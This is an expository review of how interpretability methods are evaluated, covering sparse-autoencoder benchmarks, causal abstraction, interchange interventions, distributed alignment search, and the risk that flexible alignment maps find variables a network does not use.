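In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests can't be used to certify that an SAE has found meaningful features.

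"Match" slightly overstates the result, because no single restricted version performs as well as the trained SAEs on every measure, and the headline comparison uses the best version for each. Over all models, layers and versions, the trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their description suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has essentially no chance of containing the exact direction of an arbitrary feature. But an entry whose similarity to its starting point is at the limit of 0.8 can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have learned a good deal about the features.

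The results for fully frozen directions are harder to dismiss. These directions scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE on sparse probing. Among 73,728 random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept. The high score is compatible with Chanin's finding that sparse probing tracks quality, because a score can rise with quality among trained SAEs and still be high for a random dictionary. Sparse probing may therefore be more useful for comparing SAEs than for showing that one has found real features.

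RAVEL has a similar problem on Llama-3-8B. One frozen JumpReLU version explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The RAVEL score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5, because it gets 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

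TopK's restricted versions also did nearly as well as the trained one on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified set-up, but they rely on scores that they have just shown to be insensitive to the difference between restricted and trained versions. TopK was also the best of the four architectures they ran on SynthSAEBench, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true features and their closest entries, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Raising the number of active entries from 20 to 100 increased TopK's average similarity to 0.83, so its performance also depends heavily on a setting that a user without labels would have to guess.

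### Scores for vision models

Researchers also train SAEs on the activations of vision models, using photographs that have no renderer's record. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares seven scores on 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and image collection. Some measure properties of the dictionary, such as how much its directions overlap. The monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a dictionary entry resemble one another.

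They also adapted automated interpretation to images. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid over an image. A language model generates a guess at an entry's concept from the captions of images that strongly activate the entry and the activation in each square. It then uses this guess to predict the activations in other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

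Most of the scores did not correlate strongly with one another, and none correlated strongly with automated interpretation. Three pairs had correlations beyond ±0.6, but two of these had the opposite sign from what the theory behind SAEs suggests. For example, SAEs with fewer active entries had dictionaries whose directions overlapped more, although in theory sparse entries and nearly perpendicular directions should occur together.

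Chiaburu and colleagues checked automated interpretation with a survey of 16 people. On 14 images, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The survey covered only two SAE entries, one for branches and one for water, so it can't show that the score reflects human judgement in general. A low score may also come from poor captions rather than a poor SAE. Some scores also had little chance of correlating with anything because they barely varied. For example, connectivity, a measure of how SAE entries relate to one another, was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 combinations.

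When scores disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing, but the disagreement doesn't show which of them to trust. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used labels people had given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. For each label, such as a striped belly, they looked for up to three SAE entries that together were active on the images with that label. Allowing several entries avoids penalizing an SAE for dividing a concept differently from the annotators.

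They then tested whether those entries respond to the concept itself. An image-editing model produced pairs of pictures meant to differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted, or whether a street scene contains an umbrella. The score rises if the entries for the added attribute switch on and those for the removed attribute switch off. Because the editing model, unlike a renderer, could not guarantee that nothing else changed, the researchers had to check the edits with a classifier and by eye.

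Replacing trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations clearly lowered the matching and editing scores. Three existing scores failed this check on at least one of the two collections. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a measure of whether the SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The matching score alone could also mislead. On the bird photographs, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 entries, but their responses to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then deteriorated sharply.

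Human labels can therefore replace part of what a generator supplies, but they can shape the results in the same ways. Klotz and colleagues set most of their SAEs to 32 active entries because a bird photograph has an average of 32 labelled attributes. They tried other values and found that moderate ones worked best, but someone without the labels would not have known which value to try first. Their scores cover only what the annotators listed, so an entry that reliably detects the blur of a moving wing would get no credit if "blurred wing" isn't among the labels.

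## How are high-level causal variables chosen when there is no generating program?

Annotators can list concepts to look for in a network, but the list doesn't explain how the network combines them to reach an answer. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing explanations of how the network does this. A researcher writes down a high-level causal model, a small, readable model of the steps she thinks the network carries out. She then checks whether changing a step in her model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher must choose the variables and propose an algorithm before she can search for it in the activations.

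### One swap in a same-colour task

Suppose a renderer draws two objects side by side, each red, green or blue. A network takes the image as input and outputs "same" if the colours match and "different" if they don't. One possible high-level model has three variables: the left object's colour *C*₁, the right object's colour *C*₂, and the output, which is "same" if *C*₁ = *C*₂ and "different" otherwise.

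An interchange intervention uses two images, a base and a source. Let the base show two red objects and the source two blue ones. The test of *C*₁ goes as follows:

1. Run the high-level model on the source and note that *C*₁ is blue.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but set *C*₁ to blue. *C*₂ is still red, so the expected answer is "different".
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly stand for *C*₁.
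4. Run the network on the base, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Compare the network's answer with "different".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the high-level model produce the same output. If the base and the source are the same image, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the network's output matches the high-level model's on ordinary images.

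How much a successful swap shows depends on the images. In the example, the correct answer for both images is "same", so the network couldn't arrive at "different" by copying the source's answer. If the base had shown a red and a blue object, setting *C*₁ to blue would have made the expected answer "same", which is also the source's answer, so an edit that copied the whole answer would have passed. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), a study of vision transformers that compare the shapes and colours of two objects, warns that a swap can succeed by transferring an image's label instead of its colour. Its tests include pairs of images like those in the example, with the same label but different colours.

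An edit that does nothing can also score well. With three equally common colours and randomly chosen images, the unchanged answer is the expected one whenever the old and new left colours both match the right object's colour (1/9 of cases) or both differ from it (4/9). The edit's accuracy is therefore 5/9, or 56%, rising to 78% with eight colours. A researcher can avoid this by using only swaps that should change the answer.

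### The alignment

Steps 3 and 4 require the researcher to know which activations stand for *C*₁. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the alignment map that specifies this. The map divides the network's activations into separate groups, one for each high-level variable plus one for activations that the high-level model ignores. It also matches the patterns within each variable's group to that variable's values.

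The researcher doesn't have to work out the second part by hand for intermediate variables. Whatever pattern appears in the *C*₁ group when the left object is red stands for red. If the same pattern also appears when the left object is blue, the alignment fails.

Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to dropping some low-level variables, merging groups of the others, and merging values. In the same-colour task, one would drop the activations that respond only to shape, merge those that encode the left object's colour into one variable, and merge all the patterns that occur with red objects into one value, "red".

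The main example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model first checks each pair and then compares the results. A small network, built by hand to follow these steps, was checked on every possible swap and always agreed with the high-level model. Each shape is one of three kinds, so there are only 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input and 81³ = 531,441 of a base input with two.

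### Finding where a variable lies

A variable may not have any activations to itself. Suppose there are only two colours, red (0) and blue (1), and the network stores them in two activations,

*h*₁ = (*C*₁ + *C*₂)/√2 and *h*₂ = (*C*₁ − *C*₂)/√2.

The network outputs "same" when *h*₂ is 0. Two red objects give (*h*₁, *h*₂) = (0, 0), and two blue ones give (1.41, 0). Setting *C*₁ to blue in the red image should change the output to "different". But copying *h*₁ from the blue image gives (1.41, 0), and copying *h*₂ gives (0, 0), so the network still outputs "same" in both cases.

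The swap works in rotated coordinates. Let *z*₁ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2, which equals *C*₁, and *z*₂ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2, which equals *C*₂. Copying only *z*₁ gives (*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1, 0). Rotating back gives the activations (*h*₁, *h*₂) = (0.71, 0.71), and the network outputs "different".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns a suitable rotation. If *Q* is the rotation and *D* is a matrix that keeps the first *k* rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero, the edited activations are

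*h\** = *h*<sub>base</sub> + *Q*ᵀ*DQ*(*h*<sub>source</sub> − *h*<sub>base</sub>).

The method runs the rest of the network from *h\**, compares the answer with the one the high-level model gives, and adjusts *Q* by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement, keeping the network's weights fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that when there are several variables, the rotated activations have a separate block of coordinates for each, plus a block for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. The original method required a manual search for the size of each block. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with weights between 0 and 1 that the method learns along with the rotation.

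Unlike methods that derive edits from probes, DAS learns directly from the answers the swaps should produce. Those answers come from the high-level model, so DAS can only locate a variable that has already been proposed.

### What the renderer's program contributes

In the same-colour task, the inputs to the renderer's program suggest candidate variables, such as the colour, shape, size and position of each object. The program records the values of these variables for every image, and the researcher uses the source's left colour and the base's right colour to work out the expected answer after the swap. The program can also produce any number of matched counterfactual images, such as the base image with only the left object repainted. If the network answers "same" for the repainted image but "different" after the swap, the researcher knows that the swap did something other than change the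 colour.

Here the high-level model, not the renderer, computes the expected answer from the two colours. The Edit Index in Rayworld, by contrast, required a rendering of the altered scene.

The renderer also doesn't supply every variable the network might use. For example, "the colours match" isn't one of the renderer's inputs. A researcher would think of it because of the task, and a network could compute it early and then discard the colours. The hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues similarly computes how far apart the two shapes in each pair are and doesn't carry the individual shapes forward.

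There is evidence that trained networks can do this too. *Finding Alignments* reports a perfect alignment between a network's activations and a yes-or-no variable for whether two objects were equal. The researchers could not break this representation down into representations of the two objects. The paper also reports a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether one word entails another, but that representation did break down into the identities of the words. So a network doesn't have to compute with the variables that generated its input, and even a perfect score doesn't rule out another set of variables that would pass the same test.

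### Two kinds of energy

A high-level model must also specify which changes it covers. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with an object in the earth's gravitational field. The low-level variables are velocity *v*, height *h* and mass *m*. The high-level variables are kinetic energy *K* = ½*mv*² and potential energy *P* = 9.81*mh*.

Take two objects, A and B, that have different low-level states but the same energies, and set the mass of each to 2:

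| | Velocity | Height | Mass | Kinetic energy | Potential energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9.81 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 9.81 |
| A, mass set to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 19.62 |
| B, mass set to 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4.91 |

The high-level model represents A and B identically, so it has to predict the same result for both. But the same change doubles A's energies and halves B's, so no rule stated in terms of *K* and *P* could predict both results.

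Beckers and Halpern reach this conclusion more formally. They match each low-level change to the high-level change that leaves the corresponding states possible. Fixing the mass at 2 leaves every combination of the two energies possible, because velocity and height remain free. The matching high-level change is therefore no change, even though fixing the mass alters the energies of A and B.

They solve this by keeping the variables and restricting the changes. If an experimenter may only set velocity, height and mass all at once, each permitted change corresponds to setting both energies. One could also permit relative changes, such as doubling the mass. This doubles both energies whatever the starting state, so it also corresponds to a definite change in the energies. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to cover changes of this kind, which modify how a variable gets its value instead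 of fixing the value.

Choosing the variables also means choosing which changes are permitted. Interchange interventions already restrict these changes, because they copy only patterns the network produces on some actual input. Other patterns have no meaning under the alignment.

### A theory of the task

Suppose a language model reads a company's reply to a customer and answers "polite" or "impolite". No program generated the reply from a politeness setting, so the candidate variables have to come from somewhere else.

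One way to choose the variables is to take them from a theory of the task. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) points out that people can propose a logic for adding two-digit numbers because they have mastered addition. Most people can recognise a polite reply too, but would find it much harder to write down the steps. A researcher might begin with two yes-or-no variables, whether the reply refuses the request and whether it expresses regret, and the rule that a reply is impolite only if it refuses without regret.

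She could then test the second variable with two existing replies:

| Reply | Refuses | Expresses regret | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "I'm sorry, but we can't refund this." | Yes | Yes | Polite |
| Source: "Your refund is on its way." | No | No | Polite |
| Base with the source's value for regret | Yes | No | Impolite |

As with the red and blue images, neither reply would get the expected answer on its own, so the swap can't succeed just by copying a verdict. Nobody has to write a new reply either, because the counterfactual exists only in the activations.

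But the researcher has made several choices that would have been fixed by a renderer's program. She chose the two variables and the rule, which gives the wrong answer for a reply that apologises and then insults the customer. She also has to decide the variables' values for every reply, including awkward cases such as "Unfortunately, no."

If she wants to compare the swap with the language model's response to actual text, she also needs a second reply that matches the first in everything but regret. Deleting "I'm sorry, but" leaves "We can't refund this", which removes the regret but is also shorter and more abrupt. A renderer can change one object's color while keeping its other inputs fixed, but with text a person has to judge whether the two replies differ only in regret.

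The researcher also has to decide which changes to permit. Adding "please" to a reply is like setting an object's mass, because its effect on politeness depends on the rest of the text. "Please" softens some requests but sounds impatient in "Will you please read the terms?" If the high-level variables don't distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to exclude that change or choose other variables.

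This approach assumes that the language model follows something like the researcher's theory. A low score may mean that she has the wrong variables, the wrong rule or the wrong layer. Saulus and colleagues note that testing one candidate model after another takes a lot of work, and isn't possible for systems we don't fully understand, such as a network that predicts how proteins fold.

### Concepts from experts

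Experts can often name the concepts that matter in their field without a theory of how those concepts combine. For example, people who train customer-service staff might list warmth, formality, directness and blame, and rate several thousand replies on each. A researcher would then fit a rule that predicts the language model's verdicts from these ratings, and test the rule with swaps. Agreement between raters would help show whether the concepts are clear enough to use, though raters can agree on a concept that the model doesn't use.

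The procedure assumes that the list contains everything that affects the verdict. If the model also responds to the length of a reply, and warm replies tend to be longer, the fitted rule may attribute the effect of length to warmth.

People or another language model would write the counterfactual replies, with instructions to change one concept and keep the rest. Someone would have to check the replies, as Klotz and colleagues checked their edited photographs, but checking replies would be harder because the concepts overlap. For example, an informal version of a reply may also seem warmer, and the experts would have to decide whether the warmth is a second change or part of informality.

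### Clusters of low-level variables

Another approach starts with detailed measurements and groups them. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe two kinds of grouping. The first puts several low-level variables into one cluster, and the second treats some combinations of their values as the same. In a study of diet, one could cluster the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish and treat two dishes as the same if they have equal calories, 4*C* + 9*F* + 4*P*. A dish of 5 grams of carbohydrate alone then counts as the same as one of 5 grams of protein alone, since both have 20 calories.

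Such a grouping can go wrong in the same way as the energies did. Xia and Bareinboim give a simplified model of cholesterol with two yes-or-no variables, high LDL (which promotes heart disease) and high HDL (which protects against it). Adding them gives "total cholesterol", which is 1 if exactly one of the two is high. But the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if that one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL, so no high-level model can give the right probability for a total of 1. Subtracting HDL from LDL works because it separates those two cases and merges the case where both are high with the case where neither is, and the probability of heart disease is 0.1 in both of these.

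In general, high-level variables must satisfy the abstract invariance condition, which allows two low-level settings to share a high-level value only if they have the same effect on the high-level values of everything that depends on them. If the condition holds and the low-level model is known, a simple algorithm constructs the high-level model by translating each low-level mechanism.

In most sciences the low-level model isn't known, and data alone can't replace it. Xia and Bareinboim show this with a two-dose drug that helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. Among patients who took both, 85.3% recovered, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A high-level model with just "treated" and "recovered" can match all the observed frequencies and still predict 85.3% for compulsory treatment. The researcher therefore has to add a causal diagram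 showing which clusters of variables influence which and where they may share hidden causes. In some cases the diagram and the data together determine the effect of a change, so nobody has to produce counterfactual inputs.

For the politeness judge, a researcher might use a single variable that counts all courteous phrases. "Thanks for your patience" and "thanks for nothing" would count the same. She can test this grouping by giving the language model replies that differ only in that phrase, and should reject it if the verdicts differ. She is better placed than someone studying heart disease because she can run the model on any text and, as Geiger and colleagues emphasise, measure and change its internal variables exactly.

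The invariance condition isn't enough to pick out a useful grouping. It holds trivially if every distinct reply gets its own value, but that simplifies nothing. It also holds if the only two values are "replies the model calls polite" and "replies the model calls impolite", which doesn't explain the model's judgments. A person still has to decide which distinctions belong in an explanation of politeness.

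### Learning the model from activations

Saulus and colleagues try to avoid proposing variables at all. Their method learns the high-level model from low-level measurements, which for a neural network are its activations. It assumes that the activations influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Let *Q* record which activations feed each factor and *R* which activations each factor affects. Activation *i* then influences activation *j* only if some factor *k* connects them:

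*A*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 if, for some *k*, *Q*<sub>*ik*</sub> = 1 and *R*<sub>*jk*</sub> = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The factors provably form a valid high-level model of the activations. Proving that the connections also determine the factors requires the anchor assumption that each factor has at least one activation that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor affects. Nobody has to know in advance which activations these are. The proof covers which activations connect to each factor, but it fixes the factor's values only up to a relabelling, which can be arbitrary unless some of the relationships are linear.

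In practice, the method searches for connections and mechanisms that predict the measurements well. It penalises loops, missing anchors and too many connections. The training data can include cases in which an experimenter has fixed some of the low-level variables, as it did in the synthetic tests. For a neural network, an experimenter can fix activations directly, without writing matched replies or drawing matched images.

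On synthetic data, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least some of the relationships were linear, and 0.63 when none were. The 0.83 is less impressive than it looks, because mixing the true factors with a random rotation still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where Saulus and colleagues reported this comparison. The learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93 in those settings, so their advantage over the random rotation ranged from very small to clear.

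They also trained five small networks to recognise numbers divisible by 6, which a person would probably do by checking divisibility by 2 and by 3. They then looked for three factors in each network's 96 hidden activations. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6, 0.32 for divisibility by 3, and at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 5.

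The weak match for 3 is hard to interpret. The method may have missed a variable that the networks use, or the networks may use a shortcut that works only for the numbers they were given, which went up to a million. Saulus and colleagues raise the second possibility. They leave it to future work to test whether changing the discovered factors changes a network's answers as predicted.

The method mostly moves human decisions to other steps. The theory requires the true number of factors, and for divisibility the researchers could choose three because they already had an idea of the solution. They also needed a list of arithmetical properties to compare the factors with. For the politeness judge, someone would have to guess the number of factors and then read replies that score high and low on each. If one factor is high for replies that apologise, and also for long replies that refuse a request,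 that person would have to decide whether to call it regret, and write or find short apologies to test that label.

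## Can intervention tests decide between rival sets of variables?

Suppose a network adds three numbers. One high-level model of it adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. Another adds *b* and *c* first and then adds *a*. Both give the same total for every input, so the network's ordinary answers can't favour either one. An interchange intervention, which copies a variable's value from a source input into a base input, gives the two models a chance to disagree. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 1, 7) as the source:

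| Variable swapped | Value in base | Value in source | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 3 | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| *b* + *c* | 5 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

The base's total is 6 and the source's is 12, so an edit that changes nothing or copies the whole answer can't produce 8 or 9.

The researcher still has to find the part of the network to swap. Suppose one layer has three activations,

*h*₁ = *a* + *b*, *h*₂ = *c* and *h*₃ = *a* − *b*,

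and the network outputs *h*₁ + *h*₂, so *h*₃ has no effect. The base gives (3, 3, −1) and the source gives (5, 7, 3). Copying *h*₁ produces 5 + 3 = 8. Copying any other activation or group of activations produces 6, 8, 10 or 12, but never 9. If a variable has to occupy whole activations, the test therefore supports *a* + *b* and rejects *b* + *c*.

Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations before swapping, doesn't have that restriction. The combination (*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − *h*₃)/2 equals *b* + *c*, which is 5 for the base and 8 for the source. The smallest change that moves it from 5 to 8 adds (1, 2, −1) to the base's activations. This gives (4, 5, −2), and the network outputs 4 + 5 = 9. The same procedure works for every pair of inputs, so both models now pass perfectly.

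Apart from scale, the rotated layer holds *a*, *b* + *c* and 2*b* − *c*, and the output is the sum of *a* and *b* + *c*. This description of the layer is as accurate as the one in the original coordinates, so the result doesn't depend on a flaw in the test. The swap can distinguish the two models only if something limits where a variable may lie, as the architecture sometimes does. For example, a language model that reads "1 + 2 + 3" from left to right can't hold *b* + *c* in its activations at the 2, because it hasn't read the 3 yet.

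### Maps flexible enough to fit any program

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what the test can show when the alignment map has no restrictions. Their map can be any reversible function that redescribes a layer's activations. The researcher swaps some of the new coordinates and then reverses the map. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network under five assumptions:

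1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

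None of these conditions concerns how the network reaches its answers, and they are fairly easy to satisfy. For example, the researchers prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding.

A map of this kind could pass the test for *b* + *c* by doing the addition itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute *a*, *b* and *c* from them. It puts *b* + *c* in one coordinate and everything else in the others. After the swap, the coordinates contain *a* = 1 and *b* + *c* = 8. The reversed map adds these and produces activations that make the later layers output 9. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to output 9, so passing the test doesn't show in what order the network adds, or whether it adds in steps at all.

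Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. They therefore trained increasingly flexible maps, from selections of individual activations to rotations to reversible neural networks.

One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed variable records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named. Of the four sizes of the language model Pythia tested, only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet the flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on all four sizes when the weights were still random. The untrained networks couldn't solve the task, so they couldn't have been using the variable to solve it.

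Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. One version of the task replaced the two pairs of shapes with two pairs of lists of numbers. When the proposed variables recorded which pairs matched, the maps scored over 80% on an untrained network. But when the proposed variable was the first input, accuracy stayed near 50% even on the trained network. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so the researchers suspect it lacked the capacity for the complicated function the proof requires.

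The experiment closest to the two sums used two equivalent logical formulas. Let *p*, *q* and *r* each record whether a particular pair of inputs matches. Then (*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*) always has the same truth value as *q* and (*p* or *r*). The researchers trained one network to follow the longer formula and hold its intermediate values in chosen activations of the second layer. When the map was a rotation, the longer formula passed almost perfectly at that layer, and the shorter formula scored only about 75%. For a network trained to follow the shorter formula, the shorter formula scored higher with a rotation, and the longer formula scored about 65%. With a flexible map, both formulas passed almost perfectly on both networks.

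This is good evidence that the restriction matters, because here the researchers knew which formula the network had learned to follow. It's weaker evidence that rotations find the right variables in general, since the training had put the intermediate values in separate activations, where a rotation can easily find them.

A network that wasn't trained in this way might encode a variable nonlinearly, and a rotation could miss it. A more flexible map might find the variable, but it might also find variables the network doesn't use. This is called the non-linear representation dilemma, and the researchers know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

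### Counting the explanations that pass

Many explanations remain even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They assumed each intermediate variable was the output of a logic gate, such as "and" or "or".

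The researchers began with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then started instead from circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

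As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement that passed, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates.

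These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the researchers count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. XOR is also an unusually weak test, because apart from noise it has only four inputs, which give sixteen pairs of base and source. A richer task would rule out more explanations, though a larger network would also allow more. The problem isn't confined to logic gates, since the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

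### Directions that succeed for the wrong reason

Researchers had already disputed distributed alignment search because a successful swap might mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this possibility with a network that returns its input *x*. Its hidden activations are (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. They call *h*₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0. Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output.

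Swapping along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, changes the base's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as copying *h*₃ from the source would give. The difference in *h*₁ between the two inputs determined the size of the change along this direction, and that change made *h*₂ nonzero.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Distributed alignment search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but copying all of that layer's activations increased the preference by 8%. The researchers then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. That part can't affect the model's answer, so removing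 it should hardly matter if the rest carries the variable. The effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the running total that passes between layers did much better on this check, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. An effect above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the work with advancing the field.

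The three-activation example supports part of this objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the input. The two sums had the same ambiguity. But Makelov and colleagues say that in GPT-2, such a redescription would have to mix activations from different components, which is harder to justify. Méloux and colleagues add that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling a model even if the model doesn't normally use it.

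Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise even when every direction has some effect. It requires one direction that separates the inputs by the proposed variable and another that steers the output. If the separation is clear enough, a reversible linear map can join the two directions even when the model never connects them.

The most worrying example is addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one into the tens column. If the model does the same, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates succeeded. Without further checks, the model would have appeared to have a carry variable there.

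The researchers then removed those two coordinates. The model still added with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.1% when intact and about 99.1% with two random coordinates removed instead. So it clearly didn't need those two coordinates to add. They might still have had some role, because accuracy fell slightly more than it did with random removal, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

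### Constraints that don't need a known program

Researchers who restrict the map to linear functions usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. The evidence for it is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. Another reason to prefer linear maps, which holds even if the hypothesis is false, is that they can't do much computation themselves. A linear map of two raw inputs can't compute whether they are equal, so if a rotation finds that variable, the network has probably done most of the computation. But a linear map can add, which is why the rotation could find *b* + *c* in the three-activation layer. When the variable is a sum, finding it therefore doesn't show that the network computed it.

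Testing on held-out inputs is easier to justify. A claim about how a network handles sentences with two names should hold for names the researcher didn't use. The first Pythia experiments tested on new sentences that reused the training names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. So the held-out inputs have to differ from the training inputs in what the map could have memorised, which requires some idea of what that is. Testing on held-out inputs also can't rule out an alternative that generalises, such as the rotation for *b* + *c*, which works for any three numbers.

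Comparing the result with an untrained network's, as researchers do for probes, requires even less knowledge of the task. If the trained network scores no higher, its score isn't evidence of anything it learned. But as with probes, a higher score doesn't show that the network uses the variable. The false carry variable in Llama might pass this comparison, because training may have created the direction that steers the output.

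Some preference for simplicity seems unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Simplicity makes an explanation useful to people, but treating it as evidence that the explanation is correct requires some reason to think that training favours simple algorithms. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. In the experiment with two logical formulas, preferring fewer operations would have led to the wrong choice, *q* and (*p* or *r*), for the network trained to follow the longer formula. The same preference gives no reason to choose one of the two sums over the other.

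Predicting new interventions is a harder test, because an explanation of a network should also hold for interventions other than the swaps used to fit the map. In *Parasite Features*, the researchers moved activations to points throughout the two-coordinate space and recorded how the answers changed. If the model used the carry variable there, additions with and without a carry should already lie in the regions that produce their respective answers. Instead, both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change. One diagonal separated the groups, but the answer changed by ten along the other diagonal. For comparison, the researchers also tested whether a subject is singular or plural, which the model must track to choose the verb form, and found each group in its own output region.

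This check doesn't require a known program, because the hypothesis predicts the effect of a change and running the model's remaining layers shows the actual effect. But the researcher has to choose interventions on which the rival hypotheses disagree, and sometimes a single layer offers none. In the two-sums example, every change to the three activations fits both descriptions equally well, so she would have to check whether *a* + *b* or *b* + *c* appears first in earlier layers. Large changes can also push a model into states it never reaches by itself, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

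### Three piles of blocks

Suppose a renderer draws three piles of blocks and a network reports the total. The renderer records the height of each pile, *a*, *b* and *c*, which gives the researcher a short list of quantities for building hypotheses. It also makes several of the checks stronger, because she can test a map on taller piles than she used to fit it, redraw one pile without changing the others, and choose heights for which the rival models predict different totals.

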